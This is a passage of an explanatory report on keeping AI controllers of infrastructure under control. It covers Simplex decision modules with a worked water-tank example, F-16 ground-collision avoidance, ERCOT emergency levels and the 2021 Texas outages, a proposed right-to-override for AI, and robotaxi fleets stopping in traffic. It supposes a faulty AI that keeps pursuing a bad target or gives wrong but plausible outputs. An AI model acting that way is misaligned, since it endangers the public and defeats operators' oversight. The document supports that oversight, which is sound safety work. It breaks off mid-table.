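At p = 0.5 and v = 0.5, the left side is 0.625, so the state is inside the ellipse. At p = 0.95 and v = 0, it is 1.083, so the decision module would switch, even though the object is standing still within its limits and the baseline controller would pull it back towards the centre. The ellipse is quick to check, but it leaves out some recoverable states, so the high-performance controller cannot use them.

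Alternatively, the module can simulate the recovery at every check, predicting what happens if the high-performance controller runs for one more interval and the baseline controller runs after that. If the prediction stays within the limits, the high-performance controller keeps control. This method usually lets the high-performance controller operate in a wider range of states, but it takes more computing. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that long predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

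Both methods need a model of the plant, but chemical processes typically lack a precise one, according to Foo's slides. Engineers may then have to find the recovery region by experiment. Because they can't safely experiment near an explosion limit, the region they found would cover only the conditions they were willing to test.

### A tank with a 10 m limit

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 m. With the inlet valve fully open and nobody using water, the level rises by 0.02 m a second. If the level starts 2 m below the rim, the tank overflows in 100 seconds, so the 18-minute human override in the earlier time budget would come too late.

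The decision module checks the level every 5 seconds, and the baseline controller takes 30 seconds to close the valve at a steady rate. If the module leaves the AI in control at one check, the water can rise until the next:

0.02 × 5 = 0.1 m

As the valve closes, the inflow drops steadily from its maximum to zero, so on average it is half the maximum:

½ × 0.02 × 30 = 0.3 m

The worst further rise is 0.4 m, so the module must switch if the level is 9.6 m or higher at any check. A level of 9.59 m at one check can reach 9.69 m by the next and then peak at 9.99 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique, in which engineers shrink the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the length of each time step.

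An operator can also use the calculation to decide what to improve. Checking every second would raise the threshold only to 9.68 m, while a valve that closes in 15 seconds would raise it to 9.75 m.

A fixed threshold of 9.6 m is based on a fully open valve. If the module also reads the valve's position, it can switch at a higher water level when the valve is less open. For example, if the valve is half open, the AI could open it by another sixth before the next check. The water would rise by 0.06 m in that time and by 0.13 m while the valve closed, so the module could wait until the water reached about 9.8 m.

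The threshold is only as reliable as the figures used to set it. If wear doubles the closing time to 60 seconds, the water rises by up to 0.6 m after the switch and can reach 10.3 m, even if the software works perfectly. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a plant behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works for it. For the tank, the operator should time the valve regularly and base the threshold on the slowest acceptable closing time.

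The threshold needs a separate margin for sensor error. If the sensor may read 0.1 m too low, the threshold has to come down to 9.5 m. No margin helps if the sensor sticks, so the tank still needs its independent trip. Abdi and colleagues state that their design works only if faults don't alter the sensor readings.

It must not run dry either, so the recoverable region also has a lower boundary. Suppose the hospital's supply requires at least 2 m of water and the town's demand can lower the level by 0.01 m a second. If the AI has closed the inlet, the level can fall by 0.05 m before the next check. It then drops another 0.075 m during the 15 seconds the baseline controller needs to open the valve far enough to match demand. The module must therefore switch at about 2.13 m. This works only if the supply main has water, which the operator has to monitor separately.

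### Returning control to the AI

If the module returned control as soon as the level fell below 9.6 m, an AI still pursuing a bad target would reopen the valve, and the level would soon reach 9.6 m again. Control could switch between the two controllers as often as every 5 seconds. Engineers call this rapid switching chatter, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out equipment and interrupt other components.

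A gap between the two thresholds prevents this. For example, the AI might regain control only after the level has stayed below 9.0 m for ten minutes. The water takes at least 30 seconds to rise from 9.0 m to 9.6 m, so switches to the baseline controller are at least ten and a half minutes apart, or fewer than six an hour. The baseline controller must also aim for a level below 9.0 m, such as 8.5 m, or the AI will never regain control.

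Hobbs and colleagues call a design "latched" if the backup stays in control until a separate release condition is met. The condition can be a set time, a particular state of the process, or a decision by a person who has assessed the problem. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lets the decision module return control when the system is safe and stable.

Neither an expired time limit nor a stable tank level shows that the AI has recovered. The level may be stable only because the baseline controller is running the tank. A sensible rule for infrastructure would allow one automatic return to AI control and, after a second switch to the baseline controller on the same day, send the AI through the recovery mode described earlier.

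### Making the safe command the default

A decision module is useless if it crashes along with the AI. According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the design allows for.

Abdi and colleagues describe a way to do this on a single computer. In every control cycle, the baseline controller runs first and places its command in the buffer that feeds the equipment. The complex controller then calculates its own command. The decision module runs last and replaces the baseline command only if the new one passes the check. If the AI hangs or its cloud link drops, the safe command is already in place.

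A fault in the operating system could still stop all three programs. To recover from such a fault, Abdi and colleagues use a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless the software regularly reports that the critical tasks have finished. The computer reloads its software from memory that a fault can't alter, then runs any critical task it missed. All of this has to finish before the plant needs its next command, so the approach depends on a computer that restarts very quickly. It also assumes that faults can stop the verified programs but can't make them give wrong commands, which a skilled attacker might be able to do. Abdi and colleagues tested the scheduling in a simulator.

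### Neural Simplex and retraining

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adapts the design to neural networks and adds online retraining and reverse switching, which returns control to the neural controller. When the network proposes an action that would take the system out of the recoverable region, the baseline controller takes over and the rejected action becomes a training example with a penalty. Safe actions that perform well earn a reward.

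A later version, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), compares two ways to collect examples while the baseline controller is active. The software can learn from the baseline controller's actions, or it can calculate what the neural controller would have done and simulate the result. The paper favors the first method because it needs no simulation and takes less computation.

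Retraining should reduce the number of switches, since the network is less likely to repeat a mistake. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof doesn't depend on the main controller, so engineers needn't repeat it after each change. But the operator's experience with the old network may not apply to the new one. In a water system or a power grid, it would be safer to save the examples and retrain offline, so that staff can test the new version before it takes control.

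### Unverified baselines and shields

Sometimes even the fallback, or baseline, controller is too complex to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design that does not require verifying it. At each step, the baseline controller proposes a sequence of backup commands, and the decision module checks that the whole sequence is safe. If a later proposal fails the check, the system discards it and follows the most recent sequence that passed.

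The safety checking moves from design time to run time. If the plant has a precise model, the module can simulate the sequence once. If the model is uncertain, the module has to calculate every state the plant could reach before the next decision is due. The paper demonstrates the method in simulation on groups of F-16s that avoid each other, with imperfect neural networks as controllers and more than a hundred variables. For the tank, the stored sequence could be as simple as "close the valve over 30 seconds and keep it shut", but someone would still have to check how long the town could manage with the valve shut.

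Researchers in reinforcement learning use a related mechanism called a shield. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a shield as overriding control inputs to ensure safety. A shield can also work during training, so that the software can learn to avoid an accident without having to cause one. Some shields block an action, while others correct it and leave the learning controller in charge.

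Hobbs and colleagues explain one mathematical method of correction, which finds the safe command closest to the controller's original command. Suppose the level in the tank is 9.85 m, the valve is half open, and the AI sends a command to open it further. If the valve opened further, the water could reach 10.04 m before the baseline controller stopped the rise. If the valve stayed at half, the level would peak at 9.98 m. A filter would therefore hold the valve at half, whereas Simplex would hand over to the baseline controller, which would start to close it.

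Corrections of this kind are smoother and avoid chatter, though they need more calculation. They can also hide a problem, because staff notice a switch to the baseline controller but might not notice a filter adjusting a faulty AI's commands for weeks while the plant runs normally. Operators who use a filter should count its corrections and treat a rising number as a criterion for entering a more restricted mode.

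### The aviation standard

In aviation, the standards body ASTM covers runtime assurance in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard applies to functions that developers haven't built to traditional aerospace standards, including commercial off-the-shelf products. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for meeting safety requirements. The components that provide the protection must still meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

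Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explained the reasons for the revision while it was under way. The title then covered only unmanned aircraft, but the 2021 edition's title refers to aircraft systems in general. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the revision also allows filters that adjust commands instead of switching controllers.

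The standard allows for several recovery functions in one aircraft, and these can conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time, and avoiding the ground may mean entering that airspace. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the decision module needs an order of priority. In infrastructure, a tank's high-level monitor and a pressure monitor on its supply main could conflict in the same way, so engineers have to set the order beforehand.

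### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The strongest field evidence comes from conventional automation, where a human takes the place of the AI. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16 fighters in 2014. The pilot is the high-performance controller, and the baseline controller can perform only one manoeuvre, which Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes as a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. It takes control when the predicted path, with a buffer, meets the ground, and returns control to the pilot as soon as the way is clear.

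In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw the danger in time but had no control over the student's aircraft, so he shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

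Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that six manual warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate. An unconscious pilot can't act on a warning, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

#### Why preventing crashes came third

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise puts preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The reason is that a system can't save anyone if pilots have turned it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

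In a 1995 study to define nuisance activations, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. If the system acts with less time left than that, the activation doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

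The F-16's 1.5 seconds play the same role as the tank's 0.4 m, which is the smallest margin that prevents an overflow, but the designers based the F-16's figure partly on the largest margin pilots would accept. A design works only if the margin required for safety is smaller than the one people will tolerate.

The right balance depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly many times a day because passengers can take the stairs. The tank is closer to the lift, since an unnecessary switch wastes some energy but the town keeps its water. A controller that cuts off customers to protect a grid would be closer to the F-16.

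There is little evidence on nuisance activations in service. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes how the system's predictions, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot controls have been changed since 2010 to make nuisance activations less likely. Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable. Both facts come from development and testing, and a count of false pull-ups per flight hour would be much more informative.

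#### How pilots can override it

Pilots can start the manoeuvre themselves, interrupt it or turn the system off. They can also choose between a normal mode and a low-level flying mode, whose smaller buffers give less protection but cause fewer nuisance activations.

The test team at first let the pilot override every part of the manoeuvre, but flight tests led them to restrict this. A member of the test programme, quoted on a page from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, saw an aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude because of a 0.3-second override. The team then locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, within limits, and could deactivate the whole system with a switch on the control stick.

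This arrangement would also suit a plant. During an automatic switch on the tank, an operator could close the inlet faster, but would have to deliberately deactivate the protection, which the system would log, before opening the inlet. An accidental touch of the controls then couldn't undo the recovery, but a person could still stop a baseline controller that was doing the wrong thing.

Auto GCAS also must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. It doesn't act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot therefore has no protection while the fault lasts. A plant with the same rule would need to tell its operators at once that the decision module was out of action, and probably take the AI off control until the module was working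 again.

### Simplex in infrastructure

Google's data-centre cooling system works much like Simplex, returning to on-site rules when the AI breaks a constraint. But the central idea of Simplex is to switch while the trusted controller can still recover, and it isn't clear from public descriptions whether Google set its switching limits this way.

Most published applications are in vehicles and robots. Hobbs and colleagues' table of examples includes aircraft, spacecraft, cars, walking robots and robotic arms, but no power grid, waterworks or process plant. Recent research has moved further into machine learning. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), for instance, gives implementation details for two systems with learning-based components. It is less clear how well the results carry over to infrastructure. An F-16's baseline controller has to work for a few seconds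 before the pilot takes over, whereas one on a water network may have to keep a town supplied for days.

In telecommunications, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) calls runtime assurance the missing layer in AI-controlled networks. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a comparable check for cloud computing, in which an AI agent's change must pass a gate before it takes effect. This check is probabilistic because a misguided change to a cloud system doesn't cross a physical boundary that engineers can calculate in advance.

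Networks also have many controllers that affect one another. Distributed versions of Simplex give each one its own decision module and baseline controller, but *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* notes that engineers must then prove that the controllers are safe together as well as separately. Suppose ten tanks share a supply main and all fill at once because of a faulty demand forecast. Each decision module correctly switches at 9.6 m, and all ten inlets close within the same half-minute. No tank overflows, but the sudden loss of flow could raise the pressure enough to burst the main. A safe design would have to slow or stagger the closures, so every tank would need a longer closing time and a lower switching threshold.

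## Power grids: graded emergency levels and a proposed override for AI dispatch

A power grid has to match generation to demand at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below normal (60 Hz in North America). If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage. This worsens the shortage, and the whole grid can lose power. To prevent that, grid operators cut off some customers, and they have detailed rules for when they may do so.

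These rules are the most developed example of the ladder of modes, and they govern human operators and conventional software. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes comparable rules for AI and other automation that allocates electricity, heats buildings or runs traffic signals.

### Energy Emergency Alerts

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada. Its emergency standard, EOP-011, defines three levels of Energy Emergency Alert. At Level 1, all available generation is in use and the grid operator is worried about keeping enough in reserve. At Level 2, the operator can no longer meet its expected demand and has to get customers to use less. At Level 3, the operator can't maintain its minimum reserves and is about to cut off ordinary customers or has already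 begun. The alert ends when the operator can again meet demand and its reserve requirement.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, sets numerical criteria for these levels. The table combines the criteria that ERCOT (2026) has applied since 1 September 2026 with the actions listed in its *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026). "Reserves" means capacity that can respond immediately to stop a fall in frequency.

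| Level | Entry criterion | What ERCOT may order | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserves below 2,500 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes | Emergency imports, generators that can switch over from other grids, a halt to battery charging | Reserves of 3,000 MW; emergency imports and extra generators no longer needed |
| 2 | Reserves below 2,000 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes, or frequency below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes | Public appeals, cuts by large customers paid to accept them, lower voltage on local networks | Reserves of 2,500 MW; large customers told to reconnect |
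| 3 | Reserves below 1,500 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes, or a long or deep fall in frequency | Controlled outages | Reserves of 2,000 MW; utilities told to reconnect everyone |

The Level 2 measures can save up to about 2,600 MW before any controlled outage. Half of that comes from lowering the voltage, which most customers wouldn't notice. All customers paid to reduce their electricity use in an emergency must do so before ERCOT cuts off others. ERCOT's *Leveraging load flexibility for grid reliability* (2026) describes an earlier step, not yet in operation, in which volunteers would cut their use once reserves fall below 3,100 MW.

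Every exit threshold is 500 MW above the matching entry threshold. This gap prevents rapid switching between levels, as the return thresholds do in the Simplex architecture. ERCOT reconnects customers only after reserves, excluding the part that corrects routine changes in frequency, have stayed at 1,500 MW or more for 15 minutes.

Operators have less discretion over declaring Level 3 as the grid's frequency falls further or stays low for longer. They may declare it after 20 minutes below 59.91 Hz, or at any time if the frequency settles below 59.8 Hz. They are expected to declare it after 25 minutes below 59.91 Hz, and must declare it immediately if the frequency settles below 59.5 Hz.

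ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) also makes clear who may act. It allows ERCOT's system operators to take action "up to and including shedding firm load" (cutting power to customers who haven't agreed to interruptions) to bring the network back within its limits. Operators at the Yokkaichi plant, by contrast, phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI.

ERCOT tells each utility how many megawatts to cut, based on the utility's share of past peak demand, and the utility chooses which circuits to shut off. ERCOT doesn't oversee the utilities' plans. The service floor is therefore each utility's list of protected loads, such as hospitals, whose circuits stay on. People who depend on medical equipment at home have to register with their utility before it can protect them.

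### Reserves that run out

The Level 3 threshold is 1,500 MW because that is roughly the largest single loss ERCOT plans for. If its biggest generating unit fails, the reserves fill the gap while utilities cut demand. Utilities have up to 30 minutes to do this, so ERCOT counts only reserves that can last 45 minutes.

In *Impact of Limited Duration Resources on Emergency Operations*, a presentation to ERCOT's board, Woodfin (2026) explained why this rule may fail on a grid with many batteries. The 45-minute test covers the spare capacity, but some of the batteries already supplying customers may be almost empty. If more than 1,500 MW of that supply has only five minutes of charge left when the grid reaches the Level 3 threshold, the grid can run out of reserves five minutes later. The utilities might need another 25 minutes to finish cutting demand.

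ERCOT therefore plans to add software that forecasts, in five-minute steps over at least the next hour, how much reserve the grid could sustain as batteries run down. If the forecast reserve dropped below 1,500 MW at any point in the next 45 minutes, ERCOT would declare Level 3 immediately.

Woodfin describes the calculation as complex and uncertain. Because it relies on a forecast, ERCOT may have to cut customers off while its present reserves still look adequate, and if the forecast is wrong, it will have done so unnecessarily. Faster cuts would reduce this risk, because a utility that could cut some of its demand in ten minutes would need a shorter forecast, which should be more accurate.

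### Texas, 15 February 2021

ERCOT has ordered controlled outages four times: 500 MW in 1989, 1,000 MW in 2006, 4,000 MW in 2011 and 20,000 MW in February 2021, when a winter storm brought the grid within minutes of collapse. The grid was under conventional control, so the storm tested the alert levels and the load-shedding plans behind them, but not AI dispatch.

On the evening of 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,222 MW. ERCOT had predicted a winter peak of 57,699 MW, Utility Dive reported. Power stations failed in the cold overnight, and reserves fell below the alert thresholds used at the time, first 2,300 MW and then 1,750 MW. By 1:20 a.m., 35,434 MW of generating capacity was unavailable and ERCOT had to cut demand. S&P Global (2021) reports that the first order to do so came at 1:20, while Power Magazine reports 1:25.

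The first cuts were too small. The losses that Power Magazine lists between 1:25 and 1:50 add up to almost 3,800 MW. ERCOT had cut 2,000 MW by then, according to Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021). If demand otherwise stayed level, the shortage grew by about 1,800 MW during the first 25 minutes of load shedding. In the *STPA Handbook*'s terms, the override was too weak.

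At about 1:51, the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. The grid could stay below that level for only nine minutes before more generators would disconnect, risking a statewide blackout. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes 23 seconds and fell as low as 59.302 Hz. By 1:56, ERCOT had ordered cuts totaling 8,500 MW, according to S&P Global, more than four times the amount it had cut a few minutes earlier.

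Once the frequency had fallen below 59.4 Hz, those nine minutes were the process safety time. Utilities cut load quickly enough to save the grid, but the 30 minutes that current rules allow would have been far too long. The reserve thresholds are meant to start the cuts before the frequency falls that low, but in 2021 generation failed faster than the early cuts could compensate for.

The cuts eventually reached 20,000 MW. The official inquiry, quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, called this the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. A summary of the inquiry by FERC (the federal energy regulator) and NERC, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), gives a higher total of 23,418 MW because it covers the whole event, including grids outside ERCOT.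 For more than two days, ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half its record winter peak.

#### Why the outages didn't rotate

In a rotating outage, a utility reconnects one group of circuits as it cuts off the next, so nobody is without power for long. This works only if the utility has other circuits to cut off. The 20,000 MW cut equaled 29% of peak demand on the evening before the emergency, and many utilities had almost no circuits left to rotate.

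Suppose a utility has to keep 29% of its demand switched off by rotating outages among its circuits. It exempts some circuits because they serve hospitals or because relays must be free to cut them automatically when grid frequency is low. If the exempt circuits carry half the demand, everyone else is without power 58% of the time (29 ÷ 50). That rises to 97% if the exempt circuits carry 70% of the demand, at which point the outages barely rotate.

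Utilities usually switch whole circuits, so protecting a critical site such as a hospital from rotating outages also protects every home and shop on its circuit. A utility can therefore protect much more demand than it intends to. If it gave the hospital its own circuit, it could keep the hospital running and still include the neighbours in the outages.

#### How the cuts reduced generation

Gas-fired power stations depend on wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors, and some of these run on electricity from the grid. Gas companies hadn't registered many of these electric facilities as critical, so utilities could cut them off along with ordinary customers. Less gas then reached the power stations, which generated less electricity, so ERCOT had to order further cuts.

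If every 100 MW of cuts also removes 10 MW of generation, the net gain is only 90 MW, so the grid operator has to cut about 11,100 MW (10,000 ÷ 0.9) to close a gap of 10,000 MW. The 10% is illustrative, and the true effect depends on which gas facilities lose power and how much fuel the power stations have stored.

A complete list wouldn't have prevented the emergency, since the cold itself stopped power stations from running, but it would have prevented the loss caused by the grid's own emergency plan. Utilities also needed to know what belonged on the list, and the inquiry recommended work on a guideline with criteria for identifying critical gas loads, according to Mondaq's *FERC and NERC issue critical report on February 2021 freeze*.

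#### Alerts since 2021

Later emergencies have not led to controlled outages. ERCOT's first emergency operations after the storm reached Level 2, as RTO Insider's *ERCOT Voltage Drop Leads to EEA Level 2* reported. In congressional testimony, Robb (2026) described Winter Storm Fern, which hit the Midwest, Northeast and South, as a near miss. Damage to local networks cut power to about one million people, but grid operators didn't have to shed any load. Robb lists the alerts, winter preparations and communication among the tools they used, so it is hard to tell how much the alerts contributed.

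### When the dispatch software fails

Energy Emergency Alerts address power shortages, whatever their cause. ERCOT has a separate procedure for faults in the software that dispatches generators, and a faulty AI dispatcher would probably trigger that procedure first.

The software, called security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), is a conventional optimisation program that looks for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading the network. ERCOT's procedures for system failures and energy emergencies, revised in September 2026, don't mention AI and assign every decision to human operators or conventional programs. AI may still help with forecasts or other inputs to these decisions, but judging by these procedures, no AI system has the authority to dispatch generators or cut off customers in an ERCOT emergency.

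If SCED hasn't produced a new solution for 425 seconds (about seven minutes), emergency output targets for the generators take effect automatically, and the system blocks further instructions from SCED. Operators can raise or lower these targets to control the frequency. Once SCED is producing valid solutions again, an operator removes the emergency setting and notifies the companies that run the generators and power lines.

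A program that keeps running but gives wrong answers is more dangerous than one that stops. If bad input data makes SCED's results erroneous, an operator has to notice and activate the emergency targets by hand. The procedure has no numerical test for erroneous results. ERCOT also warns that when the Resource Limit Calculator, a supporting program, fails, SCED's results are invalid even though SCED still appears to be available. A check that the software is running would miss both faults. An AI dispatcher would need an independent check on its results, because it could be wrong in ways that look reasonable to the person on shift.

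ERCOT can lose other automation in the same emergency. A program called automatic generation control corrects small differences between supply and demand, but it suspends itself at 59.5 Hz or below and stays off until an operator resets it. At the frequencies reached in February 2021, operators would have to manage without it. As a fallback, an operator phones one company with enough flexible generation and instructs it to hold the frequency steady. The company repeats the instruction, and the operator confirms that the repetition is correct.

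Operators can also override the dispatch limits of a single generator, for example when SCED can't deal with an overloaded line. They release the override after SCED has run again. ERCOT requires operators to log the reason and post a public notice whenever they take such manual action, so outsiders can see that people are overriding the software.

### The Right-to-Override proposal

ERCOT's rules give grid operators the power to intervene. Mushkani, a researcher at the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila, argues that residents and public bodies should also be able to have an automated system paused when it treats some people much worse than others. Any resident could request a pause, but only the people listed in the table could order one.

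| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or the system | 4 hours |
| 2: municipal pause | Designated municipal controller | Unequal harm, poor accessibility or poor service beyond an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| 3: civic board hold | Standing board with community representatives | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

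The software would monitor four things. One is the predicted rate of hazards, with a default limit of one in 10,000 per hour. Another is accessibility, with a limit of 30 minutes of lost access for a given group in 24 hours. Each service also has its own quality index. The fourth is a disparity ratio, which compares the harm to a designated group with the harm to everyone else:

D = (h₁ ÷ b₁) ÷ (h₂ ÷ b₂)

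For a power cut, h is the electricity people go without and b is their demand. Group 1 is the designated group and group 2 is everyone else. If group 1 loses 12% of its electricity and group 2 loses 10%, D is 12/10, or 1.2, which is the default threshold. Mushkani offers all these limits as illustrations and wants each city to set its own through public deliberation.

Each service has a fallback that engineers must validate in advance:

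- For electricity, the system rotates outages with a cap on inequality and keeps the circuits for clinics and lifts on. Machine learning no longer plays any part in dispatch. A fixed procedure takes over, designed so that the grid can survive the loss of any one component.
- A building stays between 20°C and 24°C while it is occupied, and the system doesn't turn the heating down at night if vulnerable people are present.
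- Traffic signals go back to fixed timings, with a walk phase in every cycle and no more than 60 seconds of red for pedestrians. Buses get priority on chosen routes.

#### The gating algorithm

The controller's output passes through a gate, which works as follows:

1. The controller proposes an action, and the software calculates the monitors.
2. If every monitor is within its limit, the action goes ahead.
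3. If any monitor is outside its limit, the software determines the level, logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned and applies the fallback for that level.
4. It then starts the timer for that level and opens a review.

The algorithm doesn't fit the table of authorities well. It has the software choose a level and apply the fallback immediately, but the policy part of the proposal requires the municipal controller to decide on Level 2 and the board to pass a resolution for Level 3. A city could resolve this by letting the software impose a short Level 1 pause while the responsible people decide on anything longer.

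The algorithm also has no measured exit criterion. It starts a timer but doesn't specify what happens if the timer runs out while D is still above 1.2. Under ERCOT's procedure, grid conditions determine when each emergency level ends, however long that takes.

#### The limit on unequal cuts

Mushkani offers a proof that the fallback keeps inequality within bounds. According to the proof, if D is no higher than the cap at every time step, it is also no higher than the cap for the whole period. This is true if the ratio between the two groups' demand stays constant, but it can be false if the ratio changes.

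Take two hours and a cap of 1.2:

| | Designated group | Everyone else | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Loses 60 of 100 MWh (60%) | Loses 25 of 50 MWh (50%) | 1.2 |
| Hour 2 | Loses 6 of 50 MWh (12%) | Loses 10 of 100 MWh (10%) | 1.2 |
| Both hours | Loses 66 of 150 MWh (44%) | Loses 35 of 150 MWh (23%) | 1.89 |

The fallback stays within the cap in each hour but exceeds it overall, because the designated group needs most of its electricity in the hour with the deepest cuts. People who rely on electric heating could be in this position on a cold night. The software can prevent this by keeping a running total for each group and applying the cap to the totals.

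#### The simulations

Mushkani tested the proposal in three simulations with synthetic data. The electricity simulation covers one day and two groups of customers, and the total cut is 76.51 MWh with or without the override. Under the ordinary controller, the protected group loses 49.72 MWh and D is 5.61. With the override, it loses 14.22 MWh and D falls to 0.69, so the protected group does better than the other group.

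In the building case, older people use a community centre until 10 p.m., but the controller turns the heating down at 8 p.m. An override removes the two uncomfortable hours and raises the building's daily energy use by 77 kWh, or 1.1%. On a simulated grid of 16 junctions, the median wait for pedestrians drops from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rises by 6 seconds to 54.2 seconds.

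These results are weak evidence of how a real city would fare. The ordinary electricity controller was set up with costs that put the protected group at a disadvantage, so a fallback that limits inequality was bound to do better. The simulations do give some idea of how much is lost by using each fallback, and in the building case the loss is small. City staff and community organisations helped choose the monitors and fallbacks and rehearsed the procedure in tabletop exercises, but they didn't endorse the thresholds.

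### Would it have helped in Texas?

The most useful part of the proposal would have been its preparation for an emergency. Mushkani wants operators to list protected services, walk through scenarios and practise the fallback with the people it affects. An exercise that traced the effects of a large power cut on the gas network could have revealed that utilities were about to cut off their own fuel supply, but only if someone who knew the gas network took part. The worksheet's examples of protected services are lifts, clinics and bus lines, and the groups consulted didn't include gas companies.

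During the emergency, the monitors would have needed information that operators lacked. ERCOT knew how many megawatts it had ordered each utility to cut, but it did not oversee which customers lost power. A utility knows which circuits it has switched off, but it knows which homes contain medical equipment only if their occupants have registered. Calculating the disparity ratio also requires each group's demand, which can't be measured in homes without power, so the utility would have to estimate what those homes would have used on a record cold night.

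The cap on inequality assumes that a utility can rotate its outages. If nearly all its unprotected circuits are already off, it can't meet the cap without cutting power to protected ones. The proposal doesn't specify which rule should take priority. The switch to conventional dispatch also wouldn't have changed anything in Texas, which was already using it.

The time limits fit the later part of the crisis better than the beginning. At 1:51 a.m., utilities had nine minutes to cut demand and no time to compare neighbourhoods. But some people were without power for four days, and a municipal controller with a 72-hour mandate could have used that time to order a fairer distribution. The proposal doesn't state that a utility under such an order would still have to cut every megawatt ERCOT had ordered, even if the order changed which customers lost power. Without that condition, a pause meant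 to protect one neighbourhood could bring down the whole grid.

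## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic: San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Three months later, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Stopping is the usual fallback for a driverless car, and it works well when one car needs it, but in each city a large number of cars stopped on the same evening.

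### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the safe state of a driverless car its minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering body SAE International. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Either the car or a person may bring the car to that condition.

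The definition covers the risk of a crash but not the risk of blocking traffic. A car stopped at a dark junction with its hazard lights on is unlikely to hit anything, and other drivers can usually get past. If a second car stops beside it on a two-lane street, the two cars block the street, and the queue behind them may reach back into the previous junction. A fire engine in that queue is delayed even though every robotaxi ahead of it is in its safe state. The harm can therefore grow much faster than the number of stopped cars.

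The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels, should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* explains that under such a standard, a car that reaches a minimal risk condition, or keeps moving safely while it waits for remote help, would belong in level 4. A car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way that a human driver wouldn't, would arguably belong in level 3. A level 3 car relies on a person who is ready to take over the driving, but a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat.

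California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service, requires a company to describe how its cars would stop safely after a failure, including how they would move away from active lanes "to the extent practicable". That wording allows a car to stop in a lane when it has no better option. Such a stop is best treated as one of the intermediate safe states that IEC 61508 allows for, acceptable for a minute or two until the car can reach the kerb.

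### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The most detailed timeline is in Waymo (2026), a 30 January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins to return cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
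| About 5:00 p.m. | Cars' requests for confirmation rise well above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and return of its cars |
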